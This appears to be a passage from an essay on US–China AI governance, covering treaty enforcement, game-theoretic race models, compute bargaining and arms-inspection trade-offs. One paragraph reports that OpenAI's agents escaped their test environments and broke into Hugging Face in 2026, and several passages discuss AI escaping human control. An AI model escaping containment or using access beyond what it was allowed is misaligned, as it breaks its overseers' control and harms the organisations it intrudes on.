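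A shortage of expertise is harder to overcome. Agencies need staff who can judge whether a test was a good one, and the people best able to do this can earn far more at AI companies. Chatham House says that governments also lack the legal authority to evaluate private models or compel disclosure, though this is no longer true in the EU, at least.

Competition with other countries weakens national rules before regulators apply them. In June 2026 Trump signed an order inviting developers to share frontier models with federal evaluators. Participation is voluntary, and under its terms the order can't be read as a basis for compulsory licensing. Koonin recounts that Trump had withdrawn a more ambitious draft because he didn't want to get in the way of American leadership in AI. According to Chatham House, France and Germany successfully lobbied to weaken the AI Act's requirements for the most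 general models because they were concerned about competitiveness, and Britain's government promised regulation but then concentrated on attracting American investment.

National policy is hard to make partly because there is no international agreement, which complicates the comparison between the two. A senator who fears that the testing rule would let China take the lead might vote for it if Chinese developers had to wait as well. The rivalry between the two countries therefore makes it harder both to negotiate an agreement and to win votes in Congress.

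### Law that regulates governments

So far the comparison has been between governments regulating companies and governments trying to restrain each other. Goldsmith and Levinson (2009) argue in *Law for States* that this compares two different things. National law also includes constitutional law, which regulates the state itself and, they argue, has most of the weaknesses people find in international law.

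No higher authority can make the US government obey the Constitution, just as no police force can make countries keep their treaties. The Supreme Court is part of that government and controls neither the budget nor the army, so it relies on other officials to carry out its rulings against a president. In 1788 James Madison, one of the main designers of the Constitution, wrote to Thomas Jefferson that bills of rights were "parchment barriers", which majorities in every state had repeatedly violated.

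Governments often keep to their constitutions even if nobody can force them to. Goldsmith and Levinson found that scholars of constitutional law explain this in much the same way as scholars of treaties explain why states keep to treaties. Sceptics in both fields think that rules mostly match what powerful people already want. The Supreme Court has rarely opposed a settled national majority for long, and when it blocked parts of Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal in the 1930s, the political backlash nearly destroyed it.

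Other scholars think governments give up short-term advantages for long-term ones. A party in power may let its opponents speak freely because it expects to be in opposition one day, much as a state may keep an arms treaty because it wants its rival to keep it too. Madison hoped to make the Constitution enforce itself in this way, by giving each branch of government its own reasons to resist the others. A third group believes law changes what officials and citizens want. On this view, the Supreme Court's 1954 ruling against segregated schools, which southern states resisted for years, eventually helped persuade the country that segregation was wrong.

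Goldsmith and Levinson conclude that separating national from international law is often less useful than separating law that governs states from the ordinary law that a state applies to people and companies on its territory. Constitutional and international law both govern states, while a state's courts and police enforce its ordinary law. Levinson later developed the argument in a book, *Law for Leviathan* (2024). A reviewer on the legal site Jotwell objected that game theory might explain why states comply with law but could not settle whether the law has any authority over them. The objection is a fair one to a theory of law, but it matters less for judging whether an AI rule would work.

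The two authors conceded that treaties may work less well than constitutions, since interests differ more between countries than within one. That may make it harder to agree on what counts as a violation and to keep cooperating. Another difference probably matters more for AI. A president who defies a court needs thousands of officials to go along, and many of them could face a lawsuit or prosecution under ordinary law, perhaps after the next election. A Chinese official who helped China break a treaty would run no such risk unless China's own government decided to punish him.

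Even so, the argument suggests that the testing rule would be hard to enforce against the government itself. Suppose it were an American law that also covered the armed forces, and the Pentagon began to train a model before evaluators had tested its last one. The regulator would be trying to stop another part of the executive branch, under the same president. It could not rely on the Justice Department to sue the Pentagon. Congress could cut off funding, but only if enough members found out and cared. The AI Act avoids such conflicts by excluding military and national security uses.

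Suppose the rule were part of a treaty that covered only companies. American and Chinese regulators would do the daily work, each with powers over developers in its own country. The treaty could be easy to enforce against a company but very hard to enforce against a government that had changed its mind. The Chinese government could tell its regulator to approve whatever DeepSeek submitted, and the United States could not enforce a subpoena against the official who gave the instruction.

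Companies and governments aren't always clearly separate, either. Chatham House describes some of China's AI laboratories as state-directed. A government that depends on a private developer for its military advantage may also enforce the rule against that developer about as leniently as it would against its own army.

### The European Union as a borderline case

Goldsmith and Levinson mention the long debate over whether the EU is an international or a constitutional order. Its member states founded it by a treaty that each of them ratified. But for most laws, including the AI Act, the Council needs the support of only 55% of member states, representing 65% of the population. A government can therefore be legally bound by an AI rule it voted against.

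The EU can also fine its members. In June 2024 the Court of Justice ordered Hungary to pay €200 million, plus €1 million for each day of further delay, because it had not carried out a 2020 judgment on the treatment of asylum seekers. Hungary refused to pay. The Commission cannot collect fines by force, so it began deducting the money from EU funds that Hungary was due to receive. The deductions recovered the money but did not quickly change Hungary's asylum rules.

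The EU's AI Act regulates both companies and governments, but it is easier to enforce against companies. Marcelin's *Enforcement of the AI Act* (2026) explains that national authorities and the Commission share enforcement. If a developer withholds information about a general-purpose model, the Commission can fine it directly. If a member state fails to set up the authority that the act requires, the Commission normally has to win one court case to establish the breach and another to obtain a fine. That can take years, even in the EU, the most tightly organised group of states in the world.

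| | Company under national law | Government under its own constitution | Member state under EU law | Government under an ordinary treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bound by rules it opposed? | Yes | Yes | Yes, on most subjects | Rarely |
| Who can compel evidence? | Regulators, with court orders | Courts and legislatures, if officials cooperate | The Commission, which can sue | Nobody, beyond the access the treaty grants |
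| What does a breach cost? | Fines, court orders, loss of a market | Lost elections, impeachment, adverse rulings | Court fines, which the EU can deduct from its payments | Whatever other states choose to impose |
| Can it leave? | Only by giving up the market | Only by overthrowing the constitution | Yes, at high cost | Usually, after giving notice |

A member state can leave the EU, as Britain did, but its departure came more than three and a half years after the referendum of June 2016, and British companies lost much of their easy access to the European market. For most governments, membership is worth far more than any single fine. National judges also apply EU law in ordinary cases, even against their own governments, so a minister who wants to ignore a European rule may have to defy a court in their own country.

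The United States and China have no common budget to deduct fines from, and neither would let a foreign court overrule it on frontier AI. They could still copy the EU's use of national institutions on a smaller scale. Each would write the testing rule into its own law and publish enough about its regulator's decisions for the other to notice if the regulator stopped enforcing the rule.

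## Why governments that would gain from an agreement may fail to reach one

The American and Chinese governments could both believe the testing rule would benefit them and still never agree to it. Each might expect the other to cheat, or want terms the other refuses. A president might accept terms that the Senate then rejects. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps distinguish these causes.

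### Three games

Suppose each government can either restrain its developers, for instance by making them wait for outside tests, or let them race. The tables below use invented numbers. The first number in each cell is the value of the outcome to the United States, and the second is its value to China. An outcome is stable if neither government could do better by changing only its own choice.

Someone might think that the main danger of AI is a lopsided race, because a country that fell far behind could attack its rival's data centres before the rival's lead became permanent. Getting ahead alone would then be bad even for the leader, so the two governments would be in a coordination game, where each cares mostly about doing the same thing as the other.

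| Coordination | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | 30, 30 | 0, 0 |
| **US races** | 0, 0 | 30, 30 |

The outcome is stable if both governments show restraint or if neither does. If they agreed to show restraint, neither would gain by breaking the agreement, so a public announcement might be enough.

If AI itself poses little danger and a country that races alone wins a large, lasting lead, governments instead face a prisoner's dilemma.

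| Prisoner's dilemma | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | 30, 30 | 0, 40 |
| **US races** | 40, 0 | 10, 10 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 40 by racing and only 30 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 10 by racing and nothing by holding back. Racing is better either way, and China faces the same choice, so both race and get 10 each when they could have had 30. A promise to hold back doesn't help unless breaking it brings some penalty.

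The example can also include a catastrophe that would hurt both countries, such as AI systems escaping human control. The assumed chance is 20% if one country races and 40% if both do, and the catastrophe is worth −20 to each. A country that races alone has an 80% chance of 40 and a 20% chance of −20, which averages 28. By the same calculation, a country that restrains itself while the other races averages −4, and each country averages −2 if both race.

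| Stag hunt | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | 30, 30 | −4, 28 |
| **US races** | 28, −4 | −2, −2 |

The stag hunt, also called an assurance game or trust dilemma, is named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only together, but who are each tempted to chase a hare if they doubt the others. In this game, the United States does best to show restraint if China does, but does slightly better by racing if China races. Each government would keep an agreement as long as it felt sure the other was keeping it, so the agreement has to provide reassurance more than punishment.

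With these probabilities, the game would remain a prisoner's dilemma if the loss from a catastrophe were less than 10. Between 10 and 30, it would be a stag hunt. Above 30, each country would do best to restrain itself whatever the other did, so they would need no agreement. If the risk from a lone racer were 2% rather than 20%, the loss would have to exceed 460 to remove the temptation to race alone. Two officials who want the same things can therefore disagree about which game they are in if they estimate the risk or the loss differently.

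### Which game people think it is

Opponents of a pause usually describe something like a prisoner's dilemma. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) quotes the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, which argued that a one-sided moratorium on superintelligence would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human performance at nearly all economically relevant work. The institute pointed to Alibaba's plan to reach superintelligence, backed by more than $53 billion of investment. Alibaba's chief executive announced the plan in September 2025, about a month before prominent scientists called for a ban on developing superintelligence.

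*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that the situation is a stag hunt. In its account, countries have a reason to race only if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, but a system that powerful would also be disastrous if its makers lost control of it. A rival that saw it coming would have reason to steal it or attack first, and whoever controlled it could use it against their own country's democratic institutions.

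In their best example, a government that accepts all this could still race. Suppose American officials see a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence they build, and a 20% chance that China will build one if they hold back, which they consider equally bad. They would build it. If an agreement cut the 20% to 5%, the same officials would stop, even if they cared no more about humanity than before. The argument is weaker for a government that expects AI to bring a large but not decisive military advantage. That government has less to fear from its own success, so it faces the prisoner's dilemma again.

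In the three tables, the two countries are equals. Roussel and colleagues include a capability gap in their model and assume that any country that races runs a 15% risk of catastrophe. When the two countries are nearly level and see the harm from a catastrophe as low, both race. When the gap is bigger, the leader may prefer to pause while the follower keeps going because it sees a chance to overtake, a case the tables leave out. A sincere American offer of mutual restraint would then fail. A pause is easier to sustain when winning matters less, and when neither side is sure that superintelligence is possible.

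It is unclear which game the two governments think they are playing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that only Washington appears to be promoting the idea of a race to superintelligence. If that is right, American officials may be preparing for a prisoner's dilemma when the Chinese government would accept a stag hunt. But Alibaba's plan suggests that Chinese companies, at least, are also pursuing superintelligence.

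In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, Leicht doubts that it helps to treat international AI governance as a coordination problem, because governments don't agree on how much AI matters. When the United States sorted other countries into three tiers for access to its best chips, he expected India and the European Union to bargain hard over their places. They barely did, and he concluded that their diplomats had not grasped what was at stake. He also thinks the United States needs very little from other countries on AI, since it can regulate its own developers. His argument holds for risks that American developers create, but not for a dangerous model trained in China.

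### Bargaining over the terms

"Restrain" could mean many different rules, and the two governments would rank them differently. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argued that almost every attempt at cooperation therefore begins with a bargaining problem. The parties face the problem of holding each other to the terms only after they have agreed on them.

His model has two states and two possible deals. Both states prefer either deal to none, but they disagree about which is better. Each holds out in the hope that the other will give in, and while they wait, both go without the benefits of an agreement. Once one concedes, they move into a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each keeps the deal because a breach would end cooperation.

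Governments that care more about the future are easier to hold to a deal, since they have more to lose if it collapses. Earlier theorists had concluded that this long "shadow of the future" makes cooperation more likely. Fearon pointed out that it also makes governments bargain harder, because better terms will benefit them for longer. They also have little reason to concede now, since conceding next year seems almost as good.

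Let *x* be the yearly value to the first state of the deal it prefers, and *y* the value of the other deal, on a scale from 0 to 1, with the second state getting the remainder. The yearly costs of having no deal are *c*₁ and *c*₂, and *r* is the rate at which both states discount the future. If they don't agree at once, the average wait is

*T* = (*x* − *y*) / (*r* [1 + *c*₁ + *c*₂ − (*x* − *y*)])

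In Fearon's example, *x* is 1, *y* is 0, each state's cost is 5 and the discount rate is 10% a year. The average wait is one year, and the states have a 63% chance of agreeing within that year. If the discount rate falls to 5%, the average wait doubles to two years and the chance of agreeing in the first year drops to 39%. A bigger difference between the deals also lengthens the wait, while a higher cost of having no deal shortens it.

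In a second version, neither state knows how much delay harms the other. A state that is harmed little can prove this only by waiting, so governments may put off a deal for years even when they have a lot to gain from it.

Fearon found this reasoning in a June 1955 memo by John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state. Dulles argued that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, so the United States should not give up its bargaining power for little in return. The arms race went on for more than thirty years. Trade negotiators have waited in the same way. In the Kennedy Round of global trade talks, governments made the key concessions in May 1967, just before the American president's authority to negotiate ran out.

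The model's main weakness is that it allows only two deals, while real negotiators can compromise between them. In models where negotiators can make any offer and know each other's interests, they usually agree at once. When they are unsure of each other's interests, only some models produce long delays. Bargaining also isn't always the main obstacle. Drezner (2000) found that joint economic sanctions usually fail because governments and companies violate them. Fearon himself warned that governments rarely bargain seriously over deals they don't expect to be able to enforce. The record of serious negotiations therefore understates the problem of enforcement.

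### A leader and a follower in computing power

The bargaining problem is severe in AI because almost any simple limit on computing power favours one side. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, has computing power equivalent to 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a 90% range from 36,000 to 141,000. The largest data centre in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much. Cottier and Bye identified the cooling equipment from satellite images, estimated how much power the buildings could use, and inferred from Huawei's chip sales which chips were probably inside.

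Two other Chinese sites may match or slightly exceed Horinger, and a country can spread its chips over many smaller sites, so national totals are a better guide than single sites. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the American advantage in AI compute at about nine to one. Dan Wang (2026), in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts it at roughly seven to one, but thinks American developers' best models are only six to nine months ahead.

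Suppose the United States has nine units of compute and China has one. The table shows what four simple limits would do.

| Limit | US may have | China may have | Likely objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze at today's levels | 9 | 1 | China could never catch up |
| Each may double | 18 | 2 | The gap would grow from 8 units to 16 |
| Equal cap at China's level | 1 | 1 | The US would give up eight-ninths of its compute |
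| Equal cap at the US level | 9 | 9 | The US would stand still while China caught up |

The testing rule would have similar effects, even though it sounds neutral. Suppose it required a test before any run using more than five times the compute of the developer's last one. An American company whose last run used 10 units of compute could go up to 50 without a new test, while a Chinese company whose last run used 2 could go only to 10. China would probably prefer one fixed threshold for everyone, which American companies would reach first.

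Each government also has some reason to expect better terms later. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce roughly 1/25 as much total compute as Nvidia, and think export controls make it unlikely to catch up by 2030. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the Inner Mongolian site will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, still far fewer than Colossus 2 has now. An American official who read these forecasts could see little reason to hurry. A Chinese official could point to China's vast construction of power plants, which Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has*, describe as a way to narrow the gap. Both officials could turn down a deal today because they expect their own side to gain from waiting, even though they can't both be right.

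Agreement is harder to reach if each side fears what the other would do with its share. Fearon distinguishes this problem from ordinary haggling. A state may reject a deal that would benefit it because it expects the other to turn a larger gain into a military threat later. China might refuse a freeze for this reason, and the United States might refuse equality. If either found every split threatening, adjusting the terms would not help.

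As a compromise, Parrack proposes slowing research and development on frontier models while companies continue to deploy the models they have. By his figures, if China used half its compute for research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would still have 17 times as much compute as China for everything else. China would get equality in research, and the United States would keep most of its economic advantage. But the Chinese government might reasonably see that 17-to-one ratio as equivalent to a freeze.

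Parrack also estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast. He concludes that the United States has room to slow down. By Fearon's logic, the same advantage also lets it hold out for better terms.

Negotiators could make holding out less attractive by making the agreement short. In Fearon's model, states settle sooner when a deal will matter for less time. A two-year testing agreement would give each side less reason to hold out for better terms than a permanent one, though each side would also lose less by breaking it. Negotiators could also trade concessions across subjects. Leicht thinks most of what the United States wants from other countries is outside AI, so China might offer concessions on manufacturing or trade in return for a more equal limit.

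### When nobody knows where the danger starts

Governments would find it easier to avoid a catastrophe if they knew the threshold that would trigger it. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested this with 400 students in 40 groups of ten. Each student received some money and could spend part of it on chips for a common pool. If the pool fell short of a threshold, everyone in the group lost money. Before contributing, each student proposed a target for the group and pledged an amount, but neither was binding.

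Ten groups played each of four versions of the game. In one, the students knew they needed 150 chips and that each would lose €15 if they failed. In another, the loss could be anything from €10 to €20. In a third, the loss was €15 but the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips. In the last, both the loss and the threshold were uncertain.

Groups that knew the threshold usually reached it, even when they didn't know how large the loss would be. Cooperation collapsed when groups were uncertain where the threshold was. Students in those groups pledged less than their own proposals implied, then gave less than they had pledged.

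Suppose a group is about to give exactly the 150 chips it needs. A student who holds back a €1 chip saves €1 but loses €15. If the threshold is instead equally likely to lie anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, holding back one chip raises the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point, which costs the student about 15 cents on average. Each student therefore has a reason to give less, and the pool shrinks. With these figures, holding back a chip leaves a student worse off only when the range is narrower than about 15 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg's *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* describes later experiments in which behaviour did change sharply around a dividing line of this kind.

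When countries know the threshold for catastrophe and have enough at stake, "nature herself enforces an agreement", as Barrett put it in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*. An uncertain threshold still helps a little. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that people cooperate more when they know a threshold exists, but not where it is, than when there is none.

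AI looks like the case where agreement is harder, because nobody knows how much compute, or what level of ability, would make developers lose control of a model, and better algorithms could change that threshold. If the experiments apply to AI, research that narrowed down where the danger starts would help negotiators more than further descriptions of how bad it might be.

But the dividing line depends on how large the loss is compared with the sacrifice needed to avoid it. In the laboratory, the loss was 15 times the sacrifice. A government that thought a catastrophe would be thousands of times worse than a few months' delay could have good reason to cooperate under far greater uncertainty. The experiments can't show whether governments see it that way. The students also knew from their instructions that the danger was real, whereas governments still argue about whether AI could escape control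 at all. The results are better evidence of which kind of uncertainty hinders cooperation than of what the United States and China would do.

Negotiators can also choose a line themselves, as climate negotiators did with two degrees of warming in the Copenhagen Accord (Barrett and Dannenberg 2013). Governments could, for example, agree to stop at a model that can carry out AI research without human help. But a chosen line works like a natural one only if governments believe that going even slightly past it would be disastrous.

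### How many countries have to join

A treaty to reduce pollution needs many members, and each would like the others to do the work. A treaty is self-enforcing if each party prefers to keep it, given how the others would respond to a breach. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) found that such a treaty may attract only a few members when cooperation would bring large gains.

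In a simplified model with 100 identical countries, cutting pollution costs a country 10 and brings every country, itself included, a benefit of 4. Three countries can profitably agree to cut, because each pays 10 and receives 12. If one left, the other two would stop cutting, since each would receive only 8, so all three stay. But a fourth member would gain by leaving, because the other three would keep cutting without it. The treaty therefore stays at three members, although each country would gain 390 if all 100 took part. If the benefit were only 0.3, the treaty would need 34 members to be worthwhile, but full cooperation would gain each country just 20.

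The usual reply for AI is that very few countries can build frontier models. Roussel and colleagues justify their two-player model this way, citing the concentration of compute and talent. If only the United States and China mattered, no outsiders could take advantage of an agreement between them, and each would know that if it stopped cooperating, the other would too.

This reply is strong today but may weaken, because developers could move some work to other countries and the compute needed to match today's best models will become cheaper. If ten countries could train a dangerous model in 2032, a two-party agreement from 2027 would cover much less of the problem. The first two members could try to bring in others before then. *A bargaining experiment on heterogeneity and side deals in climate negotiations* (Gosnell and Tavoni, 2017) notes that a joint climate announcement by the United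 States and China is commonly seen as an attempt to spur less motivated countries in the global talks.

### Clubs of allies

Another approach is to start with friendly countries. In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, a partnership on AI supply chains. Chatham House calls it a "coalition of capabilities", held together by economic benefits rather than common political values. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that in November 2026 the United States and eight partners agreed to identify and protect AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks involving China.

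These clubs avoid much of Barrett's problem because they can keep their benefits for members. For example, only countries that help protect the chip supply can get better access to chips. But a limit on dangerous training runs also makes outsiders safer.

The clubs also have a different purpose from the testing rule. They try to secure their members' AI industries against China, and none of their stated aims would make an American developer wait for a test. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) urges democracies to build AI infrastructure together because they have only a short time to pull ahead. A club that succeeded would widen the compute gap.

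A club that excludes China could still help with a later agreement. If it controlled the best chips, it could offer China some of them in return for limits on training, and threaten to withhold them if China broke its word. But that control could just as easily convince Chinese leaders to build their own supply chain before they negotiate. Clubs can give their members bargaining power, but they are a poor substitute for an agreement that includes China.

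### Consent at home

In *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), the political scientist Robert Putnam described diplomacy as a game on two levels. Leaders bargain with each other and, at the same time, with legislators, companies and officials at home. A country's win-set, as he called it, is the set of all deals that would win approval at home. Two leaders can reach a lasting agreement only if their countries' win-sets overlap.

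The legal form of an agreement can decide whether any deal is possible. Suppose the United States and China are negotiating over how much compute China may have, as a share of the American total. The president would accept anything up to 60% and China insists on at least 40%, so they could settle on 50%. But if 34 senators refuse to go above 30%, no treaty that China would accept can get the 67 Senate votes it needs. A congressional-executive agreement at 50% might still pass if 60 senators and a majority of the House would accept it.

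A small win-set can help a negotiator. A president who can truthfully say that the Senate would reject anything above 45% may get China to accept 45%. But China may think the president is bluffing and hold out. Xi faces fewer constraints at home, so he would find it harder to argue that others would block a deal, though he would still have to consider the army and companies such as Huawei.

The nuclear test ban shows how the need for approval at home can shape a treaty. According to Fearon, American senators demanded inspections on Soviet soil for any ban on all tests, and the Soviet government refused. In 1963 the two governments agreed to ban tests everywhere except underground, because they could detect the banned tests without inspections. John F. Kennedy considered this only part of what he wanted, but the Senate could accept it.

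Companies also try to influence what governments will accept. Chatham House reports that the digital industry spent $175 million on lobbying in Brussels in 2025, over 50% more than four years earlier. That sum covers far more than AI and doesn't measure whether the lobbying worked. Companies' interests also differ. A limit on compute would reduce chipmakers' sales, while a leading developer might welcome a freeze that kept its competitors behind.

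The American public may be more willing than the Senate to accept an agreement. Roussel and colleagues cite polling in which 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. But it is much easier to agree with that statement than to support a treaty that lets China catch up.

Opinion can also change faster than diplomats can negotiate. Leicht recalls that the EU's AI Act began as a technical law on a minor subject. Once AI became politically important, ministers reopened compromises their officials had reached, and the act almost failed. A senator voting in 2028 on a treaty negotiated in 2026 might judge it in light of AI models that didn't exist when the talks began.

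Leicht expects governments to reach serious agreements only after events have changed their incentives. He thinks the Washington Naval Treaty became possible in 1922 because Britain could no longer afford the race and the United States had little need for more ships. A smaller shock came in AI in 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Parrack, OpenAI later notified more than 100 organisations about its agents' activity, and the heads of several leading companies called for slower development. By early December, the two governments had agreed to talk, but not to any limit on training. Leicht advises drafting short, narrow agreements in advance, because leaders who meet during a crisis will have little time to write one.

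## Why inspection can prevent an agreement as well as support it

If the United States and China agreed on the wording of the testing rule, each would still want to know whether the other was keeping it. Verification is how they would find out, and inspection is its most direct form. But an American inspector looking for a forbidden training run in a Chinese data centre would also learn how many chips Huawei had delivered, how guards protected the building and perhaps what the army was doing there. A Chinese inspector in an American data centre would be close to model weights that China's developers badly want.

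In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this transparency–security trade-off is the main reason rivals so seldom limit their arms. Monitoring must reveal enough to prove a state is complying, but not so much that its rival gains an advantage in a conflict. They think fear of cheating can't be the whole explanation, because a state that was complying could prove it by letting inspectors go anywhere.

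### A model of the choice to arm

In the model, State B can build up its arms and State A can respond. In each of a series of short periods, A either acts against B or offers B a share of whatever they are disputing. Acting could mean war, air strikes, sanctions or an arms build-up of A's own, and it ends the bargaining at a cost to both. If A makes an offer, B decides whether to open itself to monitoring, whether to accept the offer, and then whether to invest in arms.

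An investment costs B *k* and succeeds within the period with probability *λ* (lambda). Success makes B stronger, and A notices it at once. If the investment fails, B must invest again to get another chance, and A detects the failed attempt with probability *τ* (tau). When B is closed to monitoring, *τ* is low because A has only its own satellites and spies, but inspections raise it.

Without a deal, B arms because a stronger B can demand a larger share. A then either puts up with this or starts an arms race or a war. A deal would save those costs, and the surplus *S* is the total value it would save. *G* is how much better off B would be after arming successfully than after A had caught it and ended the deal. The discount factor *δ* (delta), slightly below 1, converts next period's value into today's. A deal without inspections can last if

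*δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *δλG* − *k*

The right side is B's expected gain from cheating, which is the chance of success times the prize, minus the cost. The left side is B's expected loss. A can offer B at most the whole surplus as a reward for compliance. B loses that reward if its arming succeeds, because A notices, or if it fails and A detects the attempt.

Suppose *δ* is 0.98, *S* is 6, *k* is 0.1 and *G* is 18. If *λ* is 0.2, cheating is worth 0.98 × 0.2 × 18 − 0.1, or about 3.43. The reward at stake is 0.98 × 6, or 5.88, so B must face at least a 58% chance of losing it. Successful arming accounts for 20 of those percentage points. To supply the rest, A has to detect about 48% of failed attempts. A needs to detect a larger share when progress is faster, about 20% if *λ* is 0.1 and 83% if *λ* is 0.3.

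An agreement needs more monitoring when a country could gain more by cheating. Coe and Vaynman point out that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden bombs matter much less to a country that already has a hundred.

With these numbers, once *λ* passes about 0.34, A can't deter B even by detecting every failed attempt. Coe and Vaynman avoid this case by assuming that periods are short and *λ* is small, which lets them conclude that close enough monitoring will always support a deal, as long as it reveals nothing else. Their assumption is reasonable for battleships, which took years to build, but less safe for AI. A period is roughly the time A needs to notice and respond, so a government that took six months to respond to a three-month training run could face a very high *λ*.

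### How inspections can make a deal unsafe

So far there is only a floor, the least monitoring that will keep B honest. If B has to admit inspectors to reach it, A may learn things that would help it in a war or an arms race. Let *L* be the advantage A would gain by turning on B while B was open. Coe and Vaynman's condition for a deal with inspections has a second part, which we can rearrange as

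*L* + (*λG* − *k*/*δ*) ≤ *S*

A must receive at least *L* from the deal, or it would do better to exploit what its inspectors had seen. B must receive at least the amount in brackets, or it would do better to expel the inspectors and arm openly. Both amounts must come from the same surplus.

| Chance that arming succeeds in a period (*λ*) | Detection A needs (*τ*), before any leak | Largest advantage inspections may give A (*L*) |
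|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20% | 4.3 |
| 0.2 | 48% | 2.5 |
| 0.3 | 83% | 0.7 |

Faster progress squeezes the deal from both directions, since A needs to see more and B can afford to show less.

In the middle row, suppose that A would detect 10% of attempts without inspections. If each further ten percentage points gave A an advantage of 0.3 at B's expense, B could accept inspections up to a ceiling of 93% detection. A's advantage would also raise the floor slightly, to 53%, because a stronger A leaves less of the surplus to reward B. Any level between 53% and 93% would work. But if each ten points gave A an advantage of 1, the ceiling would fall to 35%, below the floor. No amount of inspection could then satisfy both states, even though an agreement would save them a lot.

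How many secrets an inspection exposes depends on what has to be inspected and what else is kept there. Verifying a ban on producing fissile material, the uranium or plutonium for a bomb, requires visits to a few large plants. Verifying a ban on turning existing material into bombs could require visits to many military bases, because the work is small in scale and looks like ordinary explosives testing. Inspectors would see far more secrets and still be less sure whether the country was complying.

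### Iraq, warships and missiles

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations required Iraq to give up its weapons of mass destruction. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, which American officials took as proof that it was hiding weapons. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on work by Gregory Koblentz, argue that Saddam Hussein was mainly protecting himself. His palaces were large enough to conceal weapons work, but he also lived in them. The office that had hidden the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether giving in to the inspectors would endanger the regime.

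This is strong evidence that Saddam feared inspections. Coe and Vaynman's claim that the two countries would have avoided war without the trade-off is more doubtful. Iraq planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended, which gave it another reason to resist permanent inspections. Removing Saddam had been official American policy since 1998, and the United States invaded in 2003 although inspectors had got into some of the palaces in the last months before the war.

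Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Shipyards built battleships slowly and in the open, so Britain's Admiralty expected to hear about any new one even without inspections. But a factory that made airliners could quickly switch to bombers. France would not limit land or air forces without inspections, and Britain would not accept them. British ministers feared that inspectors would discover how low the country's military stocks had fallen, and that France would then stop trusting Britain's promise to help defend it against Germany. Inspection itself was feasible. The Allies had closely supervised Germany's disarmament after the First World War, and both Britain and France thought this had worked.

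In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on both superpowers' missiles and bombers, with inspections. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials privately disliked the idea of Soviet inspectors almost as much. By 1972, when the two governments signed the SALT I agreement, they could count with satellites instead of inspectors. Satellite images showed missile silos but not the missiles inside, so the agreement limited silos and submarines.

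But the balance of weapons had also changed by then. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge in their appendix that a freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union with fewer weapons than the United States. By 1972 it had caught up. Fearon's bargaining problem could therefore explain why the first talks failed and the later ones succeeded, so comparing the two doesn't show how much the satellites contributed.

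The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 is better evidence, because the inspection plan changed during the talks. The treaty banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Many were on mobile launchers, which were hard to track by satellite. American negotiators demanded inspections anywhere at any time until their colleagues realised that this would also open American sites to Soviet inspectors, from Kellogg's cereal plant to factories working on stealth aircraft and radar.

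One Soviet factory was hard to monitor because it made both the SS-20 missile, which the treaty banned, and the SS-25, which it allowed. The two had identical first stages. American engineers designed an X-ray scanner for the factory gate that could tell the missiles apart by measuring the second stage, without opening their canisters. The Soviet Union could still have hidden some violations, but the United States judged that risk acceptable.

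The Soviet leaders had also changed their minds about how dangerous inspections were. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, the head of the general staff warned that inspectors in Europe would "see all that shame", meaning the disorder in Soviet divisions. The political leaders overruled him because they had concluded that the generals were mostly protecting themselves, and that inspections would give Mikhail Gorbachev more control over them. So a general can see a trade-off as much more severe than his president does, even if both know the same facts.

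Coe and Vaynman chose these cases partly for their variety. The cases show that the trade-off arose in very different settings and that negotiators took it seriously, but not how often it was decisive. The arms races in these settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but the trade-off may have caused much less of that spending. Officials' statements about spying are also imperfect evidence, because complaining about spies is a convenient way to reject a limit they dislike for other reasons. American negotiators sometimes proposed inspections that they would not have accepted themselves, confident that the Soviet Union would refuse.

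### Dual-use technology, including AI

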